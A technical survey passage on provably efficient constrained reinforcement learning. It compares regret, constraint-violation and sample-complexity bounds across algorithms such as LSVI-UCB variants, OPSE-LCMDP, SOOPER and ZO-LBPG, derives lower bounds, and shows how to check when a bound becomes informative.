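Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, add a cost multiplier to LSVI-UCB, the regression method for problems without a limit that Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Their constraint is a floor on utility. Restated for costs, the algorithm works backward from the last step before each episode and does the following at each step h:

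1. Compute the matrix Λ = I + Σφφᵀ, where the sum runs over the actions taken at step h in earlier episodes.
2. For each of those actions, add the observed reward to the estimated future reward of the state that followed. Fit a weighted sum of features to these totals by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. Do the same for cost.
3. Add the bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to the reward prediction, subtract it from the cost prediction, and cut off impossible values. Call the results Qʳ and Qᶜ.
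4. Give each action a probability proportional to exp(α[Qʳ − λQᶜ]), where λ is the multiplier. This is a softmax policy.
5. Average Qʳ and Qᶜ over these probabilities to get the state values Vʳ and Vᶜ needed at step h − 1.

After playing the policy for one episode, the learner adds η(Vᶜ − τ) to the multiplier, where Vᶜ is the value at the starting state, and clips the result to [0, 2H/ρ]. It evaluates these formulas only at visited states, so it never has to list the others.

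The bonus is called elliptical because the feature lists with the same value of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ form an ellipse. With one feature per state and action, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is 1/√(N + 1) after N visits, which is the usual rate. With shared features, the square root depends on whether earlier actions had similar features. After 100 slow drives and 100 fast ones, it is 0.100 at either speed. It is only 0.070 at x = 0.5, a speed the vehicle has never tried, because errors in the two weights partly average out. After 100 slow drives and no fast ones, it is still 1 at the fast speed, x = 1.

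At each step, these square roots add up to order √(nK) over K episodes, compared with √(SAK) in a tabular proof. Multiplying by the factor β, which is of order nH, and summing over the H steps gives a total prediction error of about H²√(n³K).

### Why a greedy policy breaks the proof

The regression in step 2 fits values that were computed from the same data, so the usual error bound for a fixed target does not apply. The standard remedy is to prove the bound for every value function the algorithm could produce. The proof uses a finite set of functions, called a cover, such that every possible value function is close to one of them. The width of the intervals then depends on the logarithm of the cover's size.

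Without a cost limit, the value of a state under a greedy policy is the largest Q among its actions, so if every Q changes by at most ε, the value also changes by at most ε.

When cost is limited, the learner chooses actions by the combined score Qʳ − λQᶜ but has to predict reward and cost separately. In the three-action example, the action with the highest combined score is B at λ = 0.999 and A at λ = 1.001. The highest score barely changes, but a greedy learner's expected reward drops from 1 to 0.4 and its expected cost from 0.9 to 0.3. Functions with similar combined scores can therefore differ widely in reward and cost, and a cover of reasonable size no longer works.

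A softmax policy changes gradually. With α = 1,000, the probability of B falls from 65% to 35% over the same range of λ. In general, a change of ε in the scores changes the action probabilities by at most 2αε in total, so a finer cover is enough. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the cover's size, so α can be very large. Ghosh and colleagues make α proportional to K, which keeps the total reward lost by not always taking the best-scoring action bounded over the whole run.

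Covering arguments are easy to get wrong. Roknilamouki and colleagues, who study step-wise limits, corrected an error in a covering argument from earlier work on constrained learning.

### How large the bounds are

The regret of the algorithm is of order

H²√(n³K) + H²√K/ρ,

and its weak violation is of order H²√(n³K). Ghosh and colleagues write the main term as √(n³H³T), where T = HK is the number of steps. (Some later tables copy this with K in place of T, which loses a factor of √H.) The regret bound of Jin and colleagues without a limit has the same main term.

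For 10 features and 10 steps, the main term is about 3,200√K. The bound becomes informative after 100,000 episodes, whether the number of states is finite or infinite. The tabular problem with 20 states and 5 actions would need 100 features, making the main term 100,000√K, compared with 4,500√K for OptCMDP. The linear bound is smaller than OptCMDP's on this problem only if 12 or fewer features describe it exactly.

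An earlier algorithm by Ding and colleagues (2021) has bounds of order nH³√K for a different model, in which the features also depend on the next state. The algorithm estimates the transition model and has to compute an n-dimensional integral at every step, which the regression method avoids.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a job-scheduling problem with ten states and two actions, using one feature for each state-action pair. The constraint violation oscillated with the multiplier and approached zero over 200,000 episodes. The experiment tests the multiplier, but not whether the learner can generalize to states it has not seen.

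### Strong violation and zero violation

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024) obtained bounds of order H²√(n³K) on both regret and strong violation in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*. But their algorithm's running time grows as K^H, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. For H = 10 steps and K = 10,000 episodes, K^H is 10⁴⁰.

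The algorithm that Kitamura and colleagues propose, OPSE-LCMDP, runs in polynomial time and has zero violation. It needs a baseline policy with a known margin d. It also uses a softmax of reward minus λ times cost, but with pessimistic cost estimates and an extra reward bonus, and it searches for λ afresh before every episode:

1. Compute the policy for the highest allowed λ. If its pessimistic expected cost is over τ, play the baseline for this episode.
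2. Otherwise, compute the policy for λ = 0. If its pessimistic cost is within τ, play it.
3. Otherwise, repeatedly halve the range of λ, always keeping an upper end whose policy passes the test and a lower end whose policy fails. Then play the policy at the upper end.

The learner plays only the baseline or a certified policy, so every episode is safe as long as the confidence bounds hold. The certificate is computed from the regression, with the bonus added to costs instead of subtracted, so it doesn't require counting states. The certified cost exceeds the true cost by at most twice the policy's expected total bonus over an episode, which depends on n and H but not on S.

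OptPess-LP and DOPE find a safe policy by solving a linear program, which is impossible with this many states. An ordinary multiplier method doesn't work either, because the algorithm has to truncate value estimates that fall outside the possible range. The truncated values are no longer linear in the occupancy measure, so strong duality can fail.

Searching for λ by repeated halving keeps the running time down. A small change in λ can change the estimated cost by up to about (KH)^H times as much, so a search in equal increments would need an enormous number of them. This appears to be the source of the K^H running time. Halving needs only the logarithm of that number of rounds, or about 230 for a million episodes of ten steps each.

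With exact values, a higher λ always gives a safer policy. Estimated costs may not always fall as λ rises, but Kitamura and colleagues prove that the policy at the highest λ passes once the learner is certain enough about the baseline's cost. The learner therefore plays the baseline in at most about n³H⁴/d² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10 million when n = H = 10 and d = 1.

The regret bound is

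H²√(n³K) + H⁴√(n⁵K)/d + n³H⁴/d².

The last term comes from the baseline episodes. Each can lose up to H in reward, so n³H⁵/d² seems the safer version. The middle term comes from the extra bonus that offsets pessimism, as in OPB. This term is about 3.2 million × √K for the same values, and the bound is uninformative for the first 100 billion episodes.

OPSE-LCMDP handles only one constraint, because with several constraints, λ becomes a list of numbers and can no longer be found by repeatedly halving a range. It also requires every episode to start in the same state. In simulations, it did not violate the constraint, while the 2024 algorithm did.

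### Losses that change between episodes

*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) lets the losses change arbitrarily from episode to episode, while the costs follow a fixed distribution. The learner sees the full loss function of each episode but only the costs of its own actions. Regret and weak violation both grow as K^(3/4).

The slower rate comes from the covering argument. The learner shifts its policy slightly after each episode, as in OptPrimalDual-CMDP. To keep the multiplier bounded, it must also occasionally mix the policy with uniformly random actions, and each mixing makes the policy's formula more complicated. After j mixings, the logarithm of the cover's size is of order j²n². Mixing after each of the K episodes would raise this to K²n², which is too large for a useful bound.

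Yu and colleagues therefore mix only once every K^(3/4) episodes, or about K^(1/4) times in total, and pull the multiplier toward zero at each update. The logarithm is then of order n²√K. Its square root adds a factor of K^(1/4) to the bonuses, so their total grows as K^(1/4) × √K = K^(3/4).

| Work | Regret | Violation | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022 | H²√(n³K) + H²√K/ρ | Weak, H²√(n³K) | Unsafe episodes can be offset |
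| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | H²√(n³K) | Strong, H²√(n³K) | Running time of order K^H |
| Kitamura and colleagues | H⁴√(n⁵K)/d | Zero | Known safe policy, one limit |
| Yu and colleagues | (H²√(n³) + nH³)K^(3/4) | Weak, (H²√(n³) + nH⁵/ρ)K^(3/4) | Full loss function revealed |

The last two rows leave out terms that grow more slowly with K. With n = H = 10 and ρ = 1, the violation bound of Yu and colleagues is uninformative for the first 10²⁰ episodes. The running time grows as K² and does not depend on the number of states. In a simulation of 100,000 episodes, weak violation rose quickly at first and later returned to zero. Yu and colleagues left open whether √K is achievable in this setting.

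### Learning the features

Choosing features that fit the transitions exactly is hard. In a low-rank CMDP, suitable features exist but the learner has to find them. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the true transition model belongs to a known, finite set of candidates. The learner repeatedly picks the candidate that makes the observed transitions most likely, and plans with that candidate's features.

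To tell the candidates apart, the learner needs data on actions its current policy would rarely take. So in round k it acts at random with probability k^(−p) and otherwise follows its latest policy. The algorithm therefore produces two sequences of policies, the ones it returns and the ones it executes, which include the random actions.

| Policies judged | Chance of a random action | Regret | Violation |
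|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 1 | √K | Weak, √K |
| Executed | k^(−1/4) | K^(3/4) | Weak, K^(3/4) |
| Returned | 1 | K^(3/4) | Strong, √K |
| Executed | k^(−1/8) | K^(7/8) | Strong, K^(7/8) |

The √K rates in the first row apply to a learner that takes all its exploratory actions at random, and the bounds exclude the regret and constraint violation from those actions. If the learner takes these actions on a real robot, the second and fourth rows are relevant. Their exponents come from a trade-off between the returned policies and the random actions. For weak violation, the policies contribute K^(1/2+p) and the random actions contribute K^(1−p), and the two are equal at p = 1/4.

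Even the bounds for executed policies leave out some of the learner's interaction with the environment. In each round, the learner runs its previous policy for a random number of steps to reach a state, then takes three exploratory actions. Zhou and colleagues do not count the steps needed to reach that state, or the three-action sequence as a whole.

For strong violation, a second algorithm raises the multiplier within each round until the policy passes a safety check based on a pessimistic estimate. If no policy passes before the multiplier reaches K^(1/4), the algorithm returns the last one anyway, so it needs no safe baseline but cannot guarantee zero violation. The proof assumes exact planning and a clear gap between the scores of the best action and the others.

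### Continuous control: SOOPER

A vehicle's dynamics are seldom linear in features that can be specified in advance. SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, assumes that the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is an unknown smooth function. The learner builds a model that predicts f and estimates a margin of error. The learner also has a cautious baseline policy, trained in a simulator or on old data.

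SOOPER can switch to the baseline in the middle of an episode. Before each action, it adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the baseline. It takes the action if the sum is below the limit τ, and otherwise the baseline acts. For example, if τ is 5, the cost so far is 3, and costs are not discounted, SOOPER takes an action with an estimated future cost of 1.5, because the total is 4.5, but rejects one with an estimate of 2.2, which brings the total to 5.2. SOOPER accounts for the danger of switching mid-episode by estimating the baseline's cost from the state the vehicle has reached.

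The learner trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over. The policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from there. This makes the training task unconstrained, so ordinary deep reinforcement learning methods apply. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the learner both to search for reward and to expand what it can certify.

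With high probability, every episode's expected discounted cost is within the limit, and regret over K episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√K. Γ is the information gain used for Gaussian processes, applied here to measurements of the dynamics. The bound grows more slowly than K only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7), a condition that holds for very smooth kernels but can fail for rougher ones. Even if Γ were 10, the bound would exceed K for the first ten million episodes. Earlier methods of this type bounded only the quality of the final policy.

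The assumptions are demanding:

- The designer knows a bound on the norm of f, which is the same number that is so hard to choose in safe Bayesian optimization, and bounds on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change.
- In every state, including those the baseline would never enter by itself, the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than that of the optimal policy.
- The optimal policy's expected cost is strictly below the limit, if only by a tiny amount. The optimum in the three-action example, which lies exactly on the limit, would not qualify.

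Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the baseline had been trained under the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five, and earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within it. It also learned to swing up a pole from camera images. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the baseline's reward without breaking the limit.

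These experiments took the margin of error from the disagreement among several neural networks, not from a kernel with a known norm bound. The results show that the switching rule works well with reasonable error estimates, but they do not test the regret theorem.

### Learning from human judgments

Companies train language models partly on human judgments of their answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) treats this training as a constrained problem of maximizing the model's helpfulness while keeping its expected harmlessness above a set minimum. The learner receives no numerical rewards or costs, only people's preferences between two answers and their judgments of whether a single answer is acceptable.

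The method, ZO-LBPG, starts from a model that already meets every constraint by a known margin. It maximizes

helpfulness + η Σ ln(margin),

where the sum runs over the constraints. As a margin shrinks, its logarithm falls ever more steeply and pushes the policy back. With η = 0.01, the gradient of a constraint has a weight of 0.1 when the margin is 0.1, and of 10 when the margin is 0.001. The learner uses a pessimistic estimate of each margin, which strengthens the push, and limits each update so that no margin loses more than half its size.

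"Zeroth-order" means the learner estimates gradients from comparisons alone. It changes the model's parameters slightly in a random direction, generates an answer with the same random seed as before, and asks people to compare the two answers. People see the altered models' answers, so these models must also be safe. The algorithm therefore keeps every margin above a fixed minimum and makes the alterations small enough to reduce a margin by at most half that minimum. As a result, with high probability, every policy the learner executes satisfies the constraints in expectation, although individual answers may still be harmful.

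There is no regret bound. The guarantee is that the final policy comes within about ε of the best one, given smooth policies and some further conditions. One of these is that near the boundary, some change to the parameters improves all the tight constraints at once. For m trainable parameters, the method needs on the order of

1/ε⁶ + m³/ε⁵ answers and 1/ε⁸ + m⁵/ε⁷ human judgments.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the leading terms do not depend on m, but these terms dominate only at very high accuracy. With just 8 parameters and ε = 0.1, the number of judgments is about 330 billion, almost all of it from the second term.

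ZO-LBPG was tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, with 8 trained parameters and judgments simulated by existing scoring models. A full run used more than 100 million simulated judgments. ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and none of the policies it executed in three runs broke the harmlessness constraint. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were unsafe. Its safe policies averaged 2.86, still better than ZO-LBPG. If the intermediate models never leave a test environment, a developer would do better to run the primal-dual method and keep one of its safe policies. ZO-LBPG is useful when real people see the answers during training.

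## What safety during learning must cost

Regret bounds are much larger for safe learners than for unconstrained learners. Part of the difference may come from suboptimal algorithms or loose proofs. Lower bounds show how much of the difference is unavoidable for any algorithm.

### Two environments that look alike

Theorists prove a lower bound by constructing two environments that produce nearly the same data but require different behavior. A learner that can't tell them apart behaves about the same way in both, so it does badly in at least one.

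Suppose there is no cost limit and the learner has two actions. One earns 0.5 on average, and the other earns either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² tries to find out which. If ε is 1/√K, K episodes are barely enough, so in one of the two cases the learner picks the worse action in a sizeable share of episodes. It loses ε each time, so its total loss is on the order of √K.

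In a larger problem, a theorist can hide one good choice among SAH combinations of state, action and step, and let it affect the reward for the rest of the episode, so that it is worth up to order H. The same reasoning then gives H√(SAHK), or

H^1.5 √(SAK),

which Liu, Li and Yang cite as the lower bound for unconstrained learning. It also applies to constrained problems, because all the costs might be zero. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 316√K, compared with 4,500√K for OptCMDP's upper bound.

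Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm achieves the lower rate, up to logarithmic factors, if its weak violation is allowed to grow at that rate too. So a limit that applies only to the average over the whole run does not increase the main term.

A learner with zero violation has a further problem. The action that would tell two environments apart may be one that it can't yet take safely, or can take only rarely. Zuo and Stradi use two pairs of environments to show that its regret must be at least of order

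√K/ρ + 1/(dρ).

All four environments have one step, three actions and a cost limit of 0.5, and the margins are at most 1/8.

### The loss from staying clear of the limit

The first pair of environments produces the term √K/ρ. They differ only in the mean cost of one action:

| Action | Reward | Mean cost in environment 1 | Mean cost in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 − d | 0.5 − d |
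| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 − ρ | 0.5 − ρ |
| Rewarding | 1 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 |

Here ε is 1/(8√K), or 0.000125 for a million episodes. The proof has four steps:

1. In environment 1, the rewarding action is slightly over the limit, so a safe learner has to mix it with something else. The cautious action offsets the most cost, but even with its help the learner must play other actions with probability at least ε/(ε + ρ) in every episode.
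2. In environment 2, the rewarding action is exactly on the limit, and the best policy always plays it.
3. The learner can tell the environments apart only by observing the rewarding action's cost, and K observations are too few. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of data is at most 4Kε² = 1/16, so no event can differ in probability by as much as 1/4.
4. A safe learner holds back in environment 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. It must therefore also hold back in environment 2 with probability at least 3/4 − δ, and there it loses 0.5 each time it plays another action.

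This adds up to a regret of at least √K/(32ρ). For a million episodes and ρ = 0.1, the learner plays another action about 1,250 times in expectation and loses about 620. (The formula gives 312, because the proof rounds down.)

The learner loses this much even if it knows all the rewards and the other two costs. The best policy lies exactly on the limit, and no finite amount of data can show that it doesn't slightly exceed it. The Slater margin ρ matters because it determines how much of a safer policy the learner must mix in to stay within the limit despite its remaining uncertainty.

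A learner that may exceed the limit a little can avoid the loss. If it always plays the rewarding action, its strong violation in environment 1 is εK = √K/8, or 125 over a million episodes. This is why the regret bound of OptCMDP, whose strong violation is of order √K, doesn't depend on the margin. Stradi and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order √K/ρ for learners whose strong violation grows more slowly than √K, so allowing a constant violation instead of none doesn't avoid the loss.

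### Does the factor 1/ρ apply to stochastic rewards?

Zuo and Stradi state their theorem for adversarial losses, which may change arbitrarily between episodes. For stochastic rewards, which follow a fixed distribution, the only lower bound listed in their comparison of earlier work is for bandits, and its √K term does not depend on the margin.

However, the rewards in the construction above are constant, which is a special case of a fixed distribution, and the proof requires only that the learner be safe in the two environments shown. The argument therefore applies unchanged to stochastic rewards, although Zuo and Stradi do not draw this conclusion. Algorithms such as OPB and DOPE+, which assume fixed reward distributions, might replace 1/d with 1/ρ in their main terms, but they can't remove the margin altogether.

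### The loss from exploring with little room

The second pair of environments produces the term 1/(dρ). It resembles the earlier example of two actions with swapped costs, but now the learner has a safe baseline, which earns nothing:

| Action | Reward | Mean cost in environment 1 | Mean cost in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.5 − d | 0.5 − d |
| X | 1 | 0.5 − ρ | 0.5 + 2ρ |
| Y | 1 | 0.5 + 2ρ | 0.5 − ρ |

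In each environment, one action is both safe and optimal, and a learner that knew which would have no regret. Until it knows, its policy has to be safe in both environments. Let p be the total probability of X and Y. The policy's expected costs in the two environments add up to 1 − 2d + (ρ + 2d)p, and this sum can be at most 1, so

p ≤ 2d/(ρ + 2d).

For ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the learner can try X or Y in at most one in six episodes. For d = 0.001, that falls to one in 51.

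The costs differ by 3ρ between the environments, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² tries to tell which environment it is in. It can make these tries in only a fraction of about d/ρ of the episodes, ignoring constants, so it needs about 1/(dρ) episodes. The construction requires d to be at most ρ/4, which keeps p at or below 1/3, so the learner loses at least 2/3 per episode during this phase.

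A learner might try to beat the lower bound by guessing the environment early and playing, say, X most of the time. The proof rules this out by considering the first policy it plays that is unsafe in either environment. The data before then look nearly the same in both, so a learner that often makes this guess where it is right must also often make it where it is wrong, which would break its safety guarantee.

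With constants included, the regret is at least 1/(1152dρ). For ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, that is less than the reward of a single episode. The theorem shows how regret must grow as the margins shrink, but the regret it requires at ordinary margins is very small.

The term √K/ρ is regret that accumulates throughout the run, because the learner never becomes certain that the best policy is within the limit. The term 1/(dρ) is regret that accumulates only at the start, while the baseline leaves little room to explore. A baseline with a wider margin reduces only the second term. Ignoring constants, for ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the first term becomes the larger of the two after 10,000 episodes.

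MA-OPS matches this lower bound in K, d and ρ. But the bound doesn't show how regret must grow with the number of states, actions or steps, because the environments used to derive it have only one step and three actions.

### The earlier bandit bound

Pacchiano and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order max(√K, 1/d²) for bandits with zero violation. This seems at first to conflict with the upper bound for MA-OPS. For d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and 100,000 episodes, 1/d² is 10,000, while the MA-OPS bound is about 4,200, ignoring constants.

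Zuo and Stradi explain that the 1/d² term comes from a construction in which the baseline already has the widest possible margin, so d = ρ and the terms 1/d² and 1/(dρ) are equal. If safer policies exist, the learner can find one and gain a wider margin. So 1/d² is unavoidable only when the baseline is about as safe as any policy can be.

A later version of the bandit bound replaces 1/d² with (1 − r₀)/d², where r₀ is the baseline's mean reward, so the loss is small when r₀ is near the maximum of 1. This matches the upper bound for the improved version of OPB, which also contains a factor of 1 − r₀. In the second construction of Zuo and Stradi, the baseline has zero reward, which makes the one-time loss as large as possible.

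### How much data a safe result requires

Sometimes only the final policy matters, for example when the learner trains in a simulator. The question is then how many samples or episodes it needs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two requirements for the policy that the learner returns:

- Relaxed feasibility: its expected reward is within ε of the best, and its expected cost may exceed the limit by at most ε.
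- Strict feasibility: its expected reward is within ε of the best, and its expected cost does not exceed the limit at all.

Strict feasibility requires more data because it turns small errors in cost into larger losses of reward. Vaswani and colleagues explain this with two actions. If one action earns 10 and costs 1 more than the limit, and the other earns nothing and costs 1 less, the best policy within the limit plays each half the time and earns 5.

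Suppose the learner overestimates the cautious action's cost by 0.1 and knows everything else exactly. To stay within the limit according to its estimates, it has to play the cautious action with probability 1/1.9, or 53%, and it earns 4.74, which is 0.26 less than it would earn if it knew the true cost.

In this example, an error of e reduces the reward by about He/(4ρ), where H is the largest possible reward. To keep the loss below ε, the learner must estimate costs to an accuracy of order ερ/H rather than ε. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so strict feasibility requires more data by a factor of order H²/ρ². Under relaxed feasibility, the learner can plan with a slightly looser limit, so a small error in cost leads to a small excess, which is permitted.

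Vaswani and colleagues study discounted problems, where a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ as much, and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. Their algorithm queries a simulator equally often at every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated problem with a primal-dual method. It plans with a limit loosened by 3ε/8 for relaxed feasibility, or tightened by an amount of order ερ(1 − γ) for strict feasibility. The numbers of samples are of order

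SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed and SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility.

The relaxed rate is the same as for a problem with no limit. The designer doesn't need to know ρ in advance, because on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ρ²) extra samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two.

They also prove that the strict rate is unavoidable. In their construction, one of SA possible actions is slightly better than the rest, and the learner doesn't know which. When the margin is of ordinary size, the difference is so small that a learner without a limit could ignore it. With a limit, the better action leaves a little more room for a route that earns high reward but uses up more of the limit, and using that room changes the total reward by order ε. The learner therefore has to find the better action by testing every candidate to the finer accuracy.

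### The same comparison without a simulator

Liu, Li and Yang obtain corresponding results for a learner that has to reach states by acting. The learner needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility, so the strict bound is larger by a factor of H²/ρ². The table uses 10 steps (H), 20 states (S), 5 actions (A) and ε = 0.1, and omits constants and logarithms.

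| Slater margin ρ | Episodes, relaxed | Episodes, strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 40 million | 4 |
| 1 | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 100 billion | 10,000 |

A main obstacle was that the learner chooses its policies with the same data it uses to estimate their value. Earlier analyses had to allow for the worst possible dependence between the two, which added factors to the bounds. Liu, Li and Yang weaken the dependence by updating the estimated transitions only when visits to some state-action pair have doubled, and using only the data collected since the last update. They also restrict the multiplier to a grid of values, so the proof only has to cover a manageable number of cases.

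The computation is heavy. For ρ = 1 and the sizes above, the theorem requires on the order of 100 million rounds of planning with each new model.

In these results, "strict" refers to the policy returned at the end, which is drawn at random from all the policies used in training. The theorem makes the weak violation zero over the whole run, so the draw has an expected cost within the limit, but individual training policies may be unsafe. The factor H²/ρ² therefore comes from requiring a safe result, even when the learner is allowed to be unsafe during training.

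A learner with zero violation can't pay less, because a random draw from its policies is also a safe result. If its regret over K episodes is R, the draw loses R/K on average. Setting ε = R/K in the strict sample bound gives a regret of at least order

H^2.5 √(SAK)/ρ.

For the sizes above and ρ = 1, this is about 3,200√K, ten times the unconstrained lower bound. The main term for DOPE+ is about 14,000√K if d is also 1, larger by a factor of √S. So when the baseline is nearly as safe as any policy can be, most of the dependence on episode length and margin in the DOPE+ bound is unavoidable. (This relies on carrying the lower bound over from discounted to episodic problems, as Liu, Li and Yang do.)

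### Long-run averages and several limits

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study tasks that never restart, where the limit applies to the long-run average cost per step. The learner again has a simulator. The number of samples depends on two quantities in place of the episode length. The bias span, D, is roughly how much the starting state can change total reward or cost beyond what the long-run average predicts. The transient time, B, bounds the expected number of steps before the process settles into states that it keeps returning to. The sample sizes are of order

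SA(B + D)/ε² for relaxed and SA(B + D)/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility.

The margin ρ is now a cost per step and can't exceed 1. For ρ = 0.1, strict feasibility requires 100 times as much data, the same ratio as in the ten-step problem with a margin of 1 per episode.

The lower bound for the part that depends on D holds however the learner uses the simulator. The lower bound for the part that depends on B holds only if the learner samples all states and actions equally often, so more selective sampling might reduce that part. The upper bounds also require a condition on how much the future reward and cost can vary.

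Strict feasibility is a weaker guarantee here than in episodic tasks. The returned policy is a mixture from which the operator draws one policy at the start and follows it forever, and the limit applies only to the average over that draw. If the drawn policy exceeds the limit, the system can stay over it permanently, whereas in an episodic task the operator draws again before the next episode.

With m limits, the known bounds grow faster. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the method of Vaswani and colleagues and obtain

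mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed and m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility.

With ten limits instead of one, the relaxed bound is therefore 10 times larger and the strict bound 1,000 times larger. At least one factor of m comes from the grid of multipliers. If each multiplier can take g values, the grid has gᵐ combinations, and the bound contains the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to m.

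The cubic growth in m is probably not necessary. Buckley and colleagues quote an earlier strict bound by Bai and colleagues that grows only linearly in m but has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). With ten limits and 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the earlier bound is ten times smaller.

### When safe exploration adds almost nothing

In reward-free learning, the learner explores without seeing any rewards, then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from the data it already has. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) state their finding for this setting in their title, *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. This finding is compatible with a necessary factor of 100 because the two results measure different things.

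In reward-free learning, the number of episodes matters, not the reward lost during them. A learner with a safe baseline can therefore run it whenever necessary, and the only effect is that learning takes more episodes. With the mixing rule of S-OPS, safety multiplies the number of episodes by at most H/d on average. The analysis of Zuo and Stradi also implies that the baseline's share of all episodes tends to zero as the learner aims for higher accuracy, if every candidate looks safe under optimistic estimates.

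Reward-free learning also needs more data to begin with, because a learner that must prepare for every possible reward function needs a good estimate of the whole transition model. The reward-free bounds that Huang, Yang and Liang list for tabular problems grow as S²A/ε², compared with SA/ε² for a single known reward. Strict feasibility multiplies the single-reward figure by H²/ρ². If S is larger than H²/ρ², reward-free learning already takes more data than the strict lower bound, so that bound doesn't imply that safety requires any extra. For ten steps and ρ = 1, this happens above 100 states. In the 20-state problem, by contrast, a learner that has to return a strictly safe policy necessarily needs extra data.

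"Nearly no additional" describes how the number of episodes grows with the accuracy and the size of the problem. A factor that depends only on the margin doesn't change these rates, however large it is. The lower bounds for strict feasibility are consistent with this, because H²/ρ² does not depend on ε. Safe exploration therefore needs few extra episodes if the learner knows a baseline whose margin is a reasonable fraction of H, but this count leaves out the reward lost during learning.

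*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the factor from the margin can be. It considers learners with several objectives, such as speed and energy use, whose relative importance is specified only after exploration. Its algorithm, PF-CSTRL, adds a reward for visiting states and actions about which it is still uncertain. The algorithm uses essentially the same mixing rule as S-OPS, and with high probability every policy it runs is safe. Once given a preference between the objectives, it computes a safe policy without further interaction.

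After K exploratory episodes, that policy falls short of the best by order

(H/d)² H⁴S² √(A/K),

plus an error from planning that more computation can reduce. (The score being compared combines the shortfalls in all the objectives.) The number of episodes needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε², as it would without a limit. But it is also proportional to (H/d)⁴, which is 10,000 for ten steps and d = 1, and 16 for d = 5. By comparison, the bound for a version that knows the preference in advance is smaller by a factor of H√S, which reduces the number of rounds about 2,000 times in the 20-state problem. In these bounds, a narrow margin adds more than not knowing the preference.

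The fourth power may be an artifact of the proof. If the argument Zuo and Stradi used to improve the bound for S-OPS also works here, it would reduce (H/d)⁴ to (H/d)².

PF-CSTRL needs the baseline's exact expected costs. If these are unknown but the baseline is known to be strictly safe, Li and colleagues have the learner run the baseline until the measured margin clearly exceeds the possible error. With one limit, ten steps per episode, d = 1, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, this takes about 8,200 episodes, and the number scales as 1/d². Without a known safe policy, the learner must first search for one, as CV-OPS does, and total violation is then constant instead of zero.

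## Checking a bound before relying on it

A published rate such as √K shows how a bound grows with K, but a designer also needs to know the bound's value for their problem and whether its assumptions hold there.

### Putting numbers into a bound

For a problem with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, a cost limit of 2.5 and a margin of 1, the main term of the DOPE+ regret bound after K episodes is 2,500√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner can never lose more than 5 per episode, so the bound is informative only when 2,500√K is less than 5K, which takes more than 250,000 episodes. The paper's abstract leaves out a second term that doesn't grow with K. That term is 125 million here, and including it raises the threshold to about 28 million episodes.

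Violation bounds need the same comparison. The expected cost of an episode can exceed a limit of 2.5 by at most 2.5.

| Bound | What it limits | Value | Informative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE+, main term | Regret | 2,500√K | 250,000 episodes |
| DOPE+, both terms | Regret | 2,500√K + 125 million | 28 million |
| OptCMDP | Strong violation | 1,100√K | 200,000 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Weak violation | 6 × 10⁷ | 25 million |

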